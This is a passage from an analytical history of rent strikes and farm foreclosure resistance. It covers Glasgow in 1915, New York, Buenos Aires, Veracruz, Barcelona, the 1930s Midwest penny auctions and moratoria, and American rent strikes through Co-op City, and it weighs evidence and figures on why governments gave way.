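Ministers described the freeze as an emergency measure for the war "and for a few months after". It soon became expensive for owners, because by 1918 the cost of building, maintaining and managing property had risen by an estimated 180%, according to Russell in *Rent Strikes*, a local history of Clydebank. Yet Parliament kept extending some form of rent control, and Gray dates its substantial repeal to the Housing Act of 1988.

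Sean Damer, one of the strike's main historians, claims in a passage Gray quotes that without the strike there would have been no 1915 Act, and without that Act no 1919 Housing Act, which subsidised councils to build homes. It is plausible that the first Act led to the second, because frozen rents discouraged private builders, while lifting the freeze during a shortage risked more unrest. Fevre cites a government housing panel that described this dilemma. But the Scottish Office estimated that Glasgow needed 57,000 new homes, and by 1921 it had only 4,500.

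### Why the government gave way

The rent strikers withheld was probably a small part of what Glasgow's landlords collected. In March 1915 a councillor said that recent increases had added £100,000, or about 5%, to the city's rents, which implies a total of roughly £2 million a year. If 25,000 households each refused an increase of £1 to £3 a year, they withheld £25,000 to £75,000 a year, or about 1% to 4% of the total. This is a rough calculation, and the loss was larger where factors sent back the old rent as well. But the loss fell on landlords, not the government, whose household payment share from these homes was close to zero.

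The government needed ships and shells from Glasgow. On 7 October more than a thousand women marched to the City Chambers, where William Reid, a shop steward at the Parkhead works, suggested in otherwise moderate language that workers would consider industrial action if wholesale evictions continued. According to Hansard, Lloyd George told the Commons six days later that landlords were "aggravating the labour unrest" and that he would ask for new powers if the complaints proved justified.

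Lord Lansdowne, himself a large landowner, was franker when he introduced the bill in the Lords. According to Hansard, he said the government wanted to remove reasons for workers to demand higher wages. He hoped that once the law protected them from excessive rents, they would hesitate before cutting output or starting an industrial conflict. Wartime law already restricted munitions workers' freedom to strike or change jobs for better pay, so a rent increase amounted to a pay cut they could do little about. Freezing rents was much cheaper for the government than raising wages, because landlords and lenders bore the cost.

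Two comparisons support the idea that war production mattered more than lost rent. Tenants in Birmingham, Leeds, Liverpool and other English cities held rent strikes or protests between 1912 and 1914 without winning rent control. In the October hearing, the sheriff gave more time to the tenants who made munitions than to the three others. Neither comparison isolates the effect of war production, because the war had also worsened the housing shortage and made landlords who evicted soldiers' families look unpatriotic. At the October march, children carried a banner saying that the landlord was attacking their home while their father was a prisoner in Germany.

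Gray reports that Damer, Joseph Melling, David Englander and Manuel Castells all treat the Glasgow strike as decisive. Englander adds that the fiercest rent disputes in Britain took place in munitions areas. The historian Iain McLean argues that nobody can be certain how much influence the strikers had, because nobody can now reconstruct what the Cabinet discussed between 17 and 23 November. Fevre replies by citing a letter that McLean also cites, in which Lloyd George wrote in July that complaints about rents almost always came from the Glasgow area.

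That letter shows that Lloyd George knew about the problem, but it is weak evidence of why he acted. Lansdowne's speech is better evidence, though ministers don't always give their real reasons in public. The government was already considering legislation before the crowd reached the court, so the events of 17 November probably sped up the law and may have made it stricter, but they did not put rents on the government's agenda. By then the strikers were demanding pre-war rents instead of asking for courts to set fair ones. The government also chose to freeze rents at pre-war levels, although Lansdowne's stated reason was that this would be simpler than investigating each home.

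A later rent strike in nearby Clydebank makes the role of the shipyards less clear. Thousands of tenants there resisted rent increases from 1920 to 1927, when the depression had weakened the local unions. They blocked evictions and brought legal challenges, and Damer believes rent control would have ended by the mid-1920s without their resistance. If he is right, tenants needed the threat of a work stoppage to win rent control quickly but not to defend it.

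### New York, 1904 to 1920

Tenants on New York's Lower East Side struck against rent increases in 1904 and again in the winter of 1907–08. Pauline Newman, a teenage garment worker, became the best-known organiser of the second strike. About 10,000 families took part, by the usual estimate, and around 2,000 won reductions. But landlords could get eviction orders quickly, and no rent law followed.

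After the United States entered the war in 1917, housebuilding slowed and rents rose repeatedly. Rent strikes spread through Brooklyn, the Bronx, Harlem and the Lower East Side. Socialists organised many of the tenant leagues, and garment unions provided members and support. Strikers picketed their own buildings, and crowds jeered the marshals who carried out evictions and the families who moved into strikers' flats. Landlords could still evict striking families, but each eviction became slower and more public, and the courts filled with cases.

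In April 1920 the state legislature let tenants argue in their defense in court that a rent increase was unjust and unreasonable. Officials then feared a wave of evictions on 1 October, when many leases ended. In late September a special session passed stronger emergency laws, which suspended most evictions of tenants willing to pay a reasonable rent. Landlords could still raise rents but might have to justify the increase to a judge. The laws exempted new buildings because legislators wanted builders to return. The US Supreme Court upheld the main restrictions in 1921, and the legislature kept extending them until they expired at the end of the decade.

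The legislators who passed these laws were hostile to the strike's organisers and had expelled five elected Socialists from the state assembly that same year. They seem to have acted more from fear of disorder and of more Socialist votes than from sympathy. Union members filled the tenant leagues, but New York had no equivalent of the Dalmuir delegate who told a judge that 8,000 war workers would stop work. Pressure came mainly from crowded courts and the very large number of voters who rented. New York tenants later won the right to withhold rent in certain circumstances, which made striking less dangerous.

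### Buenos Aires, 1907

Many immigrant families in Buenos Aires lived in *conventillos*, large houses where each family rented a room and shared a courtyard. In the second half of 1907, after landlords raised rents, the residents of one of these houses refused to pay, and the strike spread through the city within weeks. They demanded a 30% rent cut, better sanitation and an end to large deposits.

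As in Glasgow, women did much of the work of keeping officials out because they were at home in the daytime. They threw water at people who came to evict them, and women and children marched with brooms to symbolise sweeping the landlords away. Anarchists in the labour movement helped to organise the strike. The police chief, Ramón Falcón, sent armed officers to carry out evictions, and firefighters turned their hoses on the residents. During one clash, police shot dead a teenager, Miguel Pepe, and thousands joined his funeral procession.

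Some landlords withdrew their increases or made other concessions, but the strike had faded by the end of the year. The government deported a number of activists under a 1902 law that let it expel foreigners without a trial. Most of the strikers were immigrants without a vote, so politicians had less to fear from them than from New York's tenants. Argentina did not freeze rents until 1921.

### Veracruz, 1922

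Early in 1922, sex workers who rented rooms in one of the poorer districts of the Mexican port of Veracruz were among the first to refuse to pay rent. Herón Proal, an anarchist tailor, led a new tenants' union, and by the spring strikers had hung notices across the city saying they were on strike and paying no rent. Many accounts put the number of participants above 30,000. The city had only about 55,000 inhabitants, including children, so this figure must count whole families.

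The strikers demanded large rent cuts. Women led by María Luisa Marín confronted police and landlords' agents and helped stop evictions. The state governor, Adalberto Tejeda, had some sympathy for the strike and was reluctant to use force. The federal government was less patient. In July, after a conflict within the movement turned violent, soldiers attacked the tenants and arrested Proal and many others. Estimates of the number killed range from a handful to well over a hundred.

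Tenants kept organising while Proal was in prison, and in 1923, within about a year of the shooting, they won a state law regulating rents. Veracruz was Mexico's main port, and its dockers could have caused serious disruption, but some of the port's labour leaders were Proal's rivals. The tenants relied more on their numbers and on the split between the governor and the federal army than on a stoppage at the docks.

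### Barcelona, 1931

Spain became a republic in April 1931, and many workers in Barcelona expected rents to fall. The construction branch of the CNT, a large anarchist trade union federation, set up a committee that demanded a 40% cut. From July it called on tenants to stop paying if their landlord refused. The committee claimed 45,000 strikers that month and 100,000 in August. Barcelona had about a million people, so 100,000 households would have been nearly half the city. That seems high, and the committee may have counted people rather than households, or included the suburbs.

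Neighbours crowded around bailiffs to stop them entering. If an eviction went ahead, they often waited for the officers to leave, broke the lock and carried the furniture back in. The landlord then had to pay for the same eviction twice. The authorities responded by sending more police, banning the committee's meetings and jailing organisers without trial. By the end of the year they had broken the citywide strike, and the strikers did not get the general rent cut they wanted. Tenants in some districts went on refusing to pay, and some had settled for lower rents.

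### What separated rent laws from repression

Most of these numbers come from organisers, newspapers or officials with an interest in the outcome. Some are counts of households and others of people, so the table below gives only a rough sense of scale.

| Strike | Reported size | Uncertainty | Main demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow, 1915 | 20,000–25,000 households | Peak figure from a supportive newspaper; one later claim of 30,000 | No wartime increase | National freeze at August 1914 rents |
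| New York, 1907–08 | About 10,000 families | Rounded estimate | Lower rents | About 2,000 reductions; no rent law |
| New York, 1917–20 | Tens of thousands of tenants | No reliable total for a series of separate strikes | No sharp increases | Emergency rent laws of 1920 |
| Buenos Aires, 1907 | About 100,000 people or more | Counts whole families; some totals include other cities | 30% cut | Some concessions; evictions and deportations |
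| Veracruz, 1922 | More than 30,000 people | Rounded; over half the city | Large cuts | Shootings and arrests, then a state rent law in 1923 |
| Barcelona, 1931 | 45,000 rising to 100,000 | Organisers' claims; unclear whether people or households | 40% cut | Arrests; some private reductions |

Tenants blocked evictions in every city, but the results differed. The delay helped them only if the government used that time to change the law instead of sending more police. The size of the strike alone does not explain the results either, since a far larger share of the population struck in Veracruz than in Glasgow, and soldiers shot at the strikers in Veracruz.

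The demands probably made a difference. Glasgow's strikers, and most of New York's after 1917, wanted to stop increases, while tenants in Buenos Aires and Barcelona wanted to pay 30% or 40% less. A government can freeze rents at last year's level without deciding what a home is worth, and landlords keep their existing income. The organisers' politics mattered too. Anarchists who rejected the state had little interest in negotiating a law, and officials could treat their strikes as the start of a revolt. But Veracruz got its law despite an anarchist leader and a demand for large cuts, so neither explanation covers every case.

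The vote wasn't essential either. It seems to have helped in New York, but Glasgow's strikers had leverage because the war effort needed them. In 1915 no woman in Glasgow could vote for Parliament, and many of the men couldn't either.

Of the five cities, Glasgow is the clearest example of a rent strike that gained leverage from a threatened labour strike. Barcelona shows how much that leverage depended on circumstances. In September 1931 the CNT shut the city down with a general strike over its prisoners, some of them rent strike organisers. The government saw the CNT as a threat to the new republic and was not fighting a war that depended on Barcelona's factories, and it responded with troops and more arrests. The slump had also left many of the construction workers behind the rent strike without jobs, so they could not threaten to stop work.

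## Making seized farms unsaleable: foreclosure resistance in the 1930s

In the early 1930s, farmers in the American Midwest often let the sheriff auction a debtor's property but made sure it sold for almost nothing, whereas crowds in Glasgow had kept officers from reaching a tenant's door.

### How falling prices made mortgages unpayable

The First World War raised the price of American crops, and farmers borrowed to buy more land and machinery. Most of their mortgages required only interest payments until the end of the term, when the whole principal came due, according to *The Economic Consequences of Foreclosure Suspensions in the Great Depression* (Drall and Rawcliffe, 2026). Farmers could manage this as long as crops sold well or a lender would renew the loan.

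Crop prices collapsed in 1920 and again after 1929. Alston (1984), in *Farm foreclosure moratorium legislation*, blames the resulting foreclosures largely on mortgage payments that stayed fixed in dollars while farmers' earnings fell. A farmer who owed $400 a year in interest would need 400 bushels of wheat to cover it at $1 a bushel, but 1,000 at 40 cents.

*The Effectiveness of Government Policies to Alleviate Agricultural Distress* (Rucker and Alston, 1986) shows the same squeeze nationally. Between 1929 and 1932, net farm income fell from about $6.1 billion to $1.9 billion, while mortgage debt fell only from about $9.8 billion to $9.2 billion, so farmers went from owing about a year and a half of income to owing almost five years' worth. In 1932 nearly 39 farms in every 1,000 failed, compared with about three a year during the war. Farmers could rarely escape their debts by selling up,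 because land had lost value too. In Iowa it fell from $254 an acre to $68, according to Notes on Iowa's *Le Mars Farmer Revolt* (2024).

### How a penny auction worked

To foreclose, a lender applied to a court, which ordered a sale (Rucker, 1987, *The Effects of State Farm Relief Legislation on Private Lenders*). The sheriff then auctioned the property to the highest bidder, who could be the lender. If the price didn't cover the debt, some states let the lender seek a deficiency judgment, a court ruling that the borrower owed the rest. Lenders could also force the sale of livestock and machinery that a farmer had pledged for a loan.

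At a penny auction, the debtor's neighbours came in large numbers and agreed to bid only a few cents for each item. They discouraged anyone else from bidding, paid the total and gave everything back to the family. About 150 farmers did this at an early sale in Nebraska in 1931, according to North of the James' *Penny Auctions*. Bidding on the first piece of equipment opened at five cents, and when someone tried to go higher, a farmer forcefully told him not to. Nebraska Studies' *Nickel Auctions* reports that the first of these sales raised $5.35 for equipment worth hundreds or thousands of dollars.

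The tactic spread quickly in early 1933. Time's *Mortgage Respite* describes an Ohio sale that settled a $400 debt for $2.15, and an Illinois mortgage broker who collected $4.90 on a $2,500 claim. Some bidders stayed silent out of fear. At another Ohio farm, a large noose hung from the barn. In Oklahoma, an insurance company's attorney who tried to foreclose on a widow's farm was dumped from a deputy sheriff's car ten miles out of town. But even without threats, the refusal to bid removed much of the market, because local farmers were the most likely buyers of a neighbour's tractor or land.

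A hypothetical loan shows how this affected a lender. A farmer owes $2,000, secured by livestock and machinery that would normally sell for $1,200. Holding the sale costs $50, which the lender may add to the debt.

| | Ordinary auction | Penny auction |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price | $1,200 | $5 |
| Lender's receipts after costs | $1,150 | –$45 |
| Debt still owed | $850 | $2,045 |

Where lenders could still sue for the balance, a penny auction left them with a much larger legal claim than an ordinary auction would have. But to collect it, they would have had to seize the same cattle again and sell them in front of the same neighbours. *Time* and Iowa State University Library's *Farmers' Holiday* both describe penny auctions as wiping out the debt, which in these cases was probably true in practice but not in law.

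The threat of a penny auction could also push a lender to settle. If the farmer offered a $500 settlement, the lender should accept whenever the chance of a hostile crowd was above about 54%. In the earlier formula, refusing to pay raises k, the share of payments withheld, and a penny auction lowers r, the share the creditor later recovers.

The tactic was less reliable against a large lender that wanted the land itself. If an insurance company's agent managed to bid, the company could keep the farm and wait for prices to recover, which may be why crowds worked so hard to keep agents from bidding.

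### The Farmers' Holiday Association and the attack on Judge Bradley

Many of these protesters belonged to the Farmers' Holiday Association, which farmers founded in Iowa in 1932. Its members first took a "holiday" from selling their crops, hoping to raise prices, and blockaded Sioux City to keep goods from market. In early 1933 they turned to resisting foreclosures. In Minnesota, they first sent three to seven farmers to negotiate between debtor and creditor, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Farmers' Holiday Association in Minnesota*. If talks failed, they blocked roads to stop the sheriff or held a penny auction.

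Farmers used similar methods against the state. Time's *No Sale* reports that nobody bid when one Iowa county tried to sell 2,000 properties for unpaid taxes, and that within two days treasurers in 15 other counties had also failed to get bids. Officials had to postpone the sales by 30 to 60 days.

On 4 January 1933, 800 to 1,000 farmers surrounded the courthouse in Le Mars, Iowa, to stop the sale of John A. Johnson's farm, and their leaders dangled a rope. They won a temporary suspension. Governor Clyde Herring asked mortgage and insurance companies to postpone foreclosures, and on 8 February Iowa became the first state in the Depression to pass a law temporarily suspending them.

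Farmers returned to the Le Mars courthouse on 27 April, when Judge Charles C. Bradley was due to hold hearings on the new law. They demanded that he swear to sign no more foreclosure orders. When he refused, they dragged him from the courtroom, drove him blindfolded to a crossroads, put a rope around his neck and choked him until he was partly unconscious, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Dragged from Court* (1933). They also smeared his face with grease and took his trousers. Estimates of the crowd's size range from 100 to 250. Mills recounts that many of the same men had fought deputies armed with axe handles at the Primghar courthouse that morning.

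Herring declared martial law and sent in the National Guard, which held nearly 100 farmers in a stockade. Iowa State University Library lists the attack among the missteps that came before the movement faded. The attack can't have caused Iowa's moratorium, which had begun eleven weeks earlier, but the penny auctions and the Johnson protest came early enough to have contributed.

### From Iowa to other states

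Within 18 months of Iowa's law, a total of 27 states had limited or halted foreclosures, by the count in Wheelock (2008), in *Changing the Rules*. Other researchers count 25, because they leave out Arkansas and Oregon. The relief took three main forms, which some states combined:

- Courts could postpone a foreclosure.
- Borrowers got a longer redemption period, the time after a sale in which they could recover the property by paying what they owed.
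- Lenders lost some or all of their right to sue for a deficiency.

The last of these gave borrowers in law some of what a penny auction could give them only in practice.

The protests' contribution to the moratoriums is hard to establish. Alston found that a state's farm foreclosure rate was the strongest predictor of whether it adopted a moratorium, and Wheelock found that this rate mattered more where farmers made up a larger share of the population. Neither model includes a measure of protest. States with many foreclosures had more angry farmers but also more voters who needed help, so legislators might have acted without the protests. In New York, property companies successfully lobbied to extend the moratorium to commercial buildings, so the beneficiaries weren't all struggling families.

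### Why the Supreme Court allowed Minnesota's law

The US Constitution's Contracts Clause forbids states to impair contractual obligations, and courts had repeatedly used it to strike down debtor relief. Minnesota's 1933 law let a court extend the time a borrower had to redeem a foreclosed property, to 1 May 1935 at the latest, without changing the debt. During the extension, the borrower stayed in the property and paid a rent set by the court. If the borrower never redeemed it, the buyer at the foreclosure sale took full title.

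The test case concerned a house in Minneapolis rather than a farm. A court let its owners, the Blaisdells, stay for $40 a month, which went first to taxes and upkeep and then to the lender. In *Home Building and Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934), the Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes reasoned that an emergency gives a state no new powers but may justify using the powers it already has. The Court emphasised that the emergency was real, the law served the public rather than a few debtors, the relief was temporary, the lender received payments, and judges supervised the arrangement. Justice George Sutherland dissented, arguing that the framers had written the Contracts Clause to stop states from relieving debtors in hard times, so hard times could hardly excuse breaking it.

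Because of these conditions, moratoria gave the least help to people who could pay nothing. In 1935 the Court struck down Arkansas laws that let debtors keep mortgaged property for years without paying interest, taxes or rent. Drall and Rawcliffe contrast two farmers who asked state courts for more time. L.E. Julius of Iowa got an extension because he owned livestock and machinery and a federal lender had promised him $7,500. Mary Bukowski, a Minnesota widow who had paid nothing for five years, lost her extension on appeal.

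But few borrowers needed a court order. In Minnesota, fewer than 5% of those eligible applied for formal relief, because most reached private deals with lenders who wanted to avoid litigation and damage to their reputations.

### How many farms the moratoria saved

Rucker and Alston compared farm failures across the 48 states between 1925 and 1939. They separated the effect of foreclosure moratoria from the effects of farm earnings and federal lending, and accounted for high failure rates making moratoria more likely. They estimate that moratoria saved between 40,946 and 119,784 farms from 1933 to 1939. The lower figure assumes that moratoria saved the same farms every year, and the higher one that they saved different farms each year. Rucker and Alston think the true number is closer to the lower figure. If 70% of the farms saved in one year also needed saving in the next, their method gives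 about 65,000.

They also tested whether moratoria had merely postponed failures. If so, failures should have jumped when the laws expired. They found instead that failure rates stayed lower than their model would otherwise predict.

In a draft paper, Drall and Rawcliffe report a much larger effect, of at least 250,000 farms. They compared counties where many farms had mortgages with counties where few did, before and after 1933, in states with and without moratoria. In the most heavily mortgaged quarter of counties, moratoria raised the number of farms by about 15%, or roughly 300 farms in a typical county. The result held when they compared only neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders, and when they accounted for the Dust Bowl and federal relief spending.

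Rucker and Alston count failures avoided, while Drall and Rawcliffe count farms in operation, so Drall and Rawcliffe's total also includes farms that neighbours would otherwise have absorbed. Many of the people on these farms may no longer have owned them, because moratoria kept more people working in agriculture but had no clear effect on how many remained farm owners. The increase in farms first appears in the 1940 figures, after most moratoria had ended, and not in those for 1935. Drall and Rawcliffe suggest that federal crop payments and refinancing made the effect last, but the delay makes other explanations harder to rule out.

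### What later borrowers paid

Lenders who expect trouble foreclosing may lend less or charge higher interest. Alston found that private lenders made significantly fewer farm loans in moratorium states and that interest rates were higher there, though Rucker notes that the difference in rates wasn't statistically significant. In a later study that Wheelock summarises, Rucker found that debtor relief laws cut lending by banks and private individuals more than lending by insurance companies. Insurers could absorb late payments more easily because they had spread their loans across many regions.

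Drall and Rawcliffe find higher interest rates, but their draft gives inconsistent figures for the increase. Their main estimate is that by 1940 rates in the most affected counties were about 0.3 percentage points higher, or 4% above an average rate of 7.5%. This would add $15 a year to the interest on a $5,000 mortgage. Elsewhere they put the increase at 9% or 10%, which would add closer to $35. Banks failed at similar rates in states with and without moratoria, so Drall and Rawcliffe doubt that weakened banks explain the increase. They suggest instead that lenders feared another moratorium, or that the surviving farms were riskier borrowers.

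These farms were smaller and had less machinery, and farmers' children were more likely to stay in agriculture when factory work paid better. Drall and Rawcliffe count this as a drawback, though they acknowledge that nobody in 1933 could have foreseen the postwar manufacturing boom. The states did not compensate lenders for the delay. Governments that have suspended debt collection more recently have often supported lenders too, so later measures, such as the COVID-19 eviction moratoria, may affect credit differently.

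### Whether lenders gained too

Wheelock points out that moratoria may have helped lenders as a group. Suppose ten lenders each hold a mortgage on a neighbouring farm. One farm sold alone would bring $2,500, but ten sold in the same month would bring only $1,200 each, because few people could afford to buy. If all ten lenders waited a year, each farm would bring $2,000. Each lender has a reason to sell before the others, but if they all sell at once, they all lose. The lenders face the same dilemma as the tenants, and a moratorium solves it by making everyone wait.

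The argument is plausible for the early 1930s, when the local farmers who would normally have bought the land were also short of money, but nobody seems to have measured the gain. The similar bank failure rates suggest that moratoria didn't ruin lenders, but they don't show that lenders came out ahead, because federal deposit insurance was protecting banks by then.

Waiting also gave the federal government time to refinance farm mortgages. By March 1940, federal lenders held nearly $2.7 billion of them, and much of the risk of default had passed from private lenders to taxpayers. Farmers fell behind on about a third of these loans, according to Drall and Rawcliffe, but only 7% ended in foreclosure before 1944.

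## Withholding rent under legal protection: American strikes from Harlem to Co-op City

Minnesota's moratorium let the Blaisdells stay in their house as long as they paid a monthly sum set by a court. In the 1960s and 1970s, American tenants in a growing number of places gained a similar protection. If their landlord neglected repairs, they could stop paying the landlord and stay, though often only by paying a court instead.

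Gowing explains that until then, most American courts had treated the tenant's promise to pay and the landlord's duty to maintain the building as separate. A tenant without heat in January still owed January's rent, and the landlord could evict them for withholding it.

### Harlem, 1963–64

New York had a partial exception. Section 755 of its law on eviction cases let a judge pause a nonpayment case if the building was dangerous and the tenants paid their rent into court. Jesse Gray, a Harlem tenant organiser, led the strike that brought this procedure into wide use.

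The Harlem rent strike began in November 1963 with thirteen families on 117th Street, according to BlackPast's *Jesse Gray (1923-1988)*. *Harlem's Rent Strike and Rat War* (Jackson, 2006) describes how the tenants brought three dead rats to court on 30 December. Their two buildings had 129 code violations between them. Early rulings favoured the tenants, but Jackson concludes that they won only the right to stay in decrepit flats while paying rent to the courts instead of their landlords.

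The strike's size is uncertain. Wikiwand's *Jesse Gray*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, gives 30,000 tenants in one passage and 15,000 tenants in 300 to 500 buildings in another. Either figure may be an organiser's claim. The thirteen families who came to court are much better documented.

Jackson thinks the strikers had a deeper grievance against the city. Fewer than one in a hundred homes were vacant, and from the late 1950s the housing authority secretly gave white applicants priority for a third of its low-income flats. Black families in dangerous buildings often had nowhere else to go, and landlords' repairs could not change that. Mayor Robert Wagner responded with a million-dollar "war on rats", which Jackson argues drew attention away from the shortage.

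The political scientist Michael Lipsky studied the strikes in detail and called the rent strike a "poor man's weapon" in the title of a 1969 article. He argued that poor tenants protest to bring in people with more influence because they have little to bargain with themselves. Officials can then satisfy those people with visible gestures while doing little about the housing, a pattern the rat campaign fits well.

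The strike did lead to one legal change, Article 7-A, which the state passed in 1965. It let tenants in a dangerous building ask a court to appoint an administrator, who would collect the rents and spend them on repairs and fuel. Lawson and Johnson (2013), in *Tenant responses to the urban housing crisis, 1970-1984*, report that tenants rarely used it before 1974. The administrator had to be a lawyer, accountant, architect or property manager, and few people in those professions wanted such hard work for so little pay. In 1974 the state opened the job to tenants.

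### The promise that a home is habitable

In 1970 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., went further, holding in *Javins v. First National Realty Corp.* that a tenant's duty to pay rent depends on the landlord keeping the home in decent condition. Lawyers call the landlord's obligation the implied warranty of habitability, because it applies even if the lease doesn't mention repairs. Almost every state now recognises it, but Gowing notes that only some let tenants enforce it by withholding rent. New York wrote the warranty into law in 1975.

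Suppose a tenant who pays $1,000 a month withholds three months' rent because the heating has failed. At the eviction hearing, the tenant must prove the defect and usually must also prove that the landlord knew about it and had time to fix it. If the judge decides the unheated flat was worth 20% less, the tenant owes $2,400 and may have only days to pay. If the tenant can't prove the case, the full $3,000 is owed.

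Places that allow withholding typically make tenants put the money in escrow. Some let tenants do this without a judge's approval, while others require it first, and tenants who are already behind on rent usually don't qualify. Gowing describes judges in Baltimore who delayed approval for months, one of whom called escrow "rent avoidance". An escrow account shows the court that the tenant can pay, but it also reassures the landlord. An owner who is short of cash may still miss a mortgage payment, but a wealthy one can wait without making the repairs.

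Gowing counts 32 jurisdictions that give tenants some protection from retaliation for organising, and 19 without any general protection. Even with such a law, a landlord may find another reason to evict, such as an old debt or a relative who has moved in without permission. Hearings often follow within days of the notice, and about 90% of landlords bring a lawyer, compared with 10% of tenants. Even when a tenant wins, federal law generally allows tenant-screening companies to report the eviction case for seven years.

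Some New York tenants tried to avoid depositing their rent with the courts. In 1970 two lawyers close to the Metropolitan Council on Housing, a federation of tenant groups, devised the "rolling rent strike". Strikers refused to use escrow. If they had to, they paid the landlord and then withheld the next month's rent, so the landlord had to start again. Lawson and Johnson found that this gave strikers more bargaining power, partly because landlords feared the strikers would leave with the money. By the mid-1970s, tenants had less need of rolling strikes because judges were encouraging them and their landlords to settle in the courthouse corridors, and because they could win rent reductions under the new habitability law.

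### St. Louis, 1969

Public housing tenants in St. Louis knew that the housing authority had no money to give them. "We know they are broke," one tenant, Ed Roy Harris, said in December 1968, according to Bunk's *Inside the St. Louis Rent Strike of 1969*. Letters and calls to the state had achieved nothing, and Harris thought politicians were more likely to respond to action.

The authority had repeatedly raised rents. Belt Magazine reports that nearly two-thirds of the tenants lived mainly on welfare, and that Missouri paid them less than half of what it calculated a household needed. Many tenants were spending at least 60% of their income on housing.

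Black women led the St. Louis rent strike, which ended on 29 October 1969, according to Urban Review STL's *Fifty Years Since the St. Louis Rent Strike of 1969 Ended* (2019). MLK50, a Memphis news site, reports that tenants withheld more than $600,000 over nine months and brought the housing authority close to bankruptcy. The tenants won seats on its board, better pest control and security, and a rent limit of 25% of income.

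Jean King, one of the strike's leaders, testified about it before the US Senate. That December, Congress limited rents in public housing to 25% of a tenant's income. MLK50 and the historian Michael Karp credit the strike with influencing the law. King's testimony and the timing support that claim, but public housing tenants in other cities also faced rising rents, so Congress might have acted without the strike.

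For a family that had been paying 60% of its income, the limit cut the rent by more than half. The authority's costs did not fall, so repairs now depended on Congress replacing the lost rent. Congress raised the limit to 30% in 1981.

### Co-op City, 1975–76

The largest rent strike in American history took place at Co-op City, in the northeast Bronx, which has about 15,370 homes and housed more than 50,000 people at the time. The residents were technically shareholders rather than tenants. They had bought shares for $450 a room, and they paid monthly carrying charges for the mortgage, utilities and upkeep. The United Housing Foundation, a non-profit developer with close ties to trade unions, had built the complex with a low-interest state mortgage.

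Inflation, rising interest rates, the marshy site and corruption helped push that mortgage from $235 million to $390 million, according to Vital City's *The Real Story of Co-op City*. The developer had promised monthly charges of $22 a room, but by 1975 the state wanted $53.50. For a four-room flat, that meant $214 instead of $88.

Residents tried the courts first. Frazier (2006) reports that their first committee lost its case against the increases, and in June 1975 the US Supreme Court ruled that residents could not sue under federal securities law over the sale of their shares. That month a later committee, led by Charles Rosen, a former printer, began the strike. Habitability law did little to help them because their main complaint was about the charges, not the condition of their homes.

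Estimates of how many households took part vary. The historian Annemarie Sammartino puts support at "over 75 percent" in *An Overlooked Bronx Tale Gets a Fresh Telling* (Center for New York City Affairs) and at about 80% in Vital City, while Lawson and Johnson put it above 90%. These figures imply roughly 11,500 to 13,800 homes.

The strikers kept writing cheques, which the organisers hid at undisclosed locations. The cheques eventually totalled $25 million. Spread over thirteen months and 80% of the homes, that is about $156 per home a month, or $39 a room in a four-room flat, which is plausible given the charges. The cheques showed that residents were able to pay. Until they were cashed, the money also stayed in thousands of separate bank accounts, where the state would have struggled to seize it.

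### Why the state needed the money

The New York State Housing Finance Agency had sold bonds to pay for Co-op City, and it relied on residents' charges to pay the bondholders. If the agency missed a payment, investors might demand higher interest on its next bonds or refuse to buy them. At an illustrative interest rate of 6%, thirteen months' interest on $390 million would be about $25 million, roughly the amount the strikers withheld.

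The strike also came at a bad time for the state. New York City nearly went bankrupt in 1975, and so did the Urban Development Corporation, another state body that financed housing. Sammartino, in *After the Rent Strike*, argues that the size of the mortgage made Co-op City "too big to fail". The British government could freeze Glasgow's rents in 1915 at landlords' expense, but New York State was itself owed money by Co-op City.

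According to Columbia University's *Coop City*, the state threatened to foreclose and evict the residents, who would have lost the money they had paid for their shares. But mass evictions would have left the state with thousands of empty flats and even less income. The developer's leaders resigned from the board, the state took over management, and it never carried out its threats.

### What the settlement cost

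Mario Cuomo, then New York's secretary of state, negotiated a settlement in 1976. The strikers received an amnesty, and residents took control of the development. According to Columbia University, the strikers handed over $20 million in back payments. Lawson and Johnson say they had withheld $25 million, and Columbia doesn't explain the difference.

Residents also took responsibility for the debt. Their managers had to collect enough to pay the mortgage first and then all the running costs. In July 1977, charges began rising to nearly the level residents had rejected two years earlier, and each household had to pay another $50 a room towards its shares. Rosen now headed the management team, and in 1979 residents voted the strike's leaders out. Grad (1980) reported in the *Co-op City Times* that more than 1,400 residents packed an auditorium in January 1980 over the next increase and the unpaid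 cost of repairing construction defects.

Residents had hoped to save money by managing the place better. Richard Ravitch, a developer who advised the governor, concluded that these savings could not close the gap. Sammartino quotes him as writing that saving $1 million a year would lower charges by only 14 cents a room each month. That figure must be wrong, because it implies nearly 40 rooms in every flat. With four rooms per flat, however, the reduction would still be only about $1.36 a room each month.

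Sammartino calls resident control a "pyrrhic" victory because residents now had to manage the debt that had given them leverage over the state. That seems right for the late 1970s but too harsh over a longer period. She writes in Vital City that the state has since spent hundreds of millions of dollars on maintenance and repairs, first because of the strike and later for fear of another. The largest flats now cost at most $1,875 a month including utilities, which is cheap for New York, although Co-op City's mortgage is larger than it was when construction ended.

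She also believes that fear of similar strikes, together with austerity, discouraged the city and state from building affordable housing on this scale again. The strike may have contributed, but the state programme had already stopped construction in 1974.

### Proposals for a right to strike

Few strikers can threaten a state's credit. Gowing proposes four changes that would help smaller groups:

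- Legislatures could slow evictions by raising filing fees, allowing more time before hearings or limiting how many cases a landlord may file in a given period.
- Tenants could withhold rent without first putting it in escrow, since they can't know how much they will owe after a settlement.
- Landlords would have to bargain in good faith, and tenants could withhold rent if they refused. Demanding more than tenants could be expected to pay would count as evidence of bad faith.
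- All of a landlord's tenants could withhold rent if any one of them had an uninhabitable home, including tenants who were already behind.

No American jurisdiction required landlords to bargain with tenants when Gowing wrote, though some cities have since moved toward requiring it. She rejects an older proposal for a government board to hear disputes and decide when tenants may withhold rent, because she thinks officials have used labour law to narrow workers' right to strike.

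A limit on filings would probably help strikers most. If a landlord facing fifty strikers could file only five cases a month, the last cases would not begin until the tenth month. The limit would do less for tenants who give in as soon as they receive court papers, and Gowing cites research showing that landlords often file cases to make tenants pay rather than to remove them.

### The case for landlords

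Owners must pay taxes, insurance and loan payments whether or not tenants pay rent, and the owner of the invented 100-flat building can't cover these bills once strikers withhold slightly more than 13% of the rent. Gowing tells critics of strikes during the COVID-19 pandemic that landlords should not expect to make the same profit afterwards. This is a reasonable reply to an owner who would only lose profit, but not to one who couldn't pay the property tax or replace a boiler.

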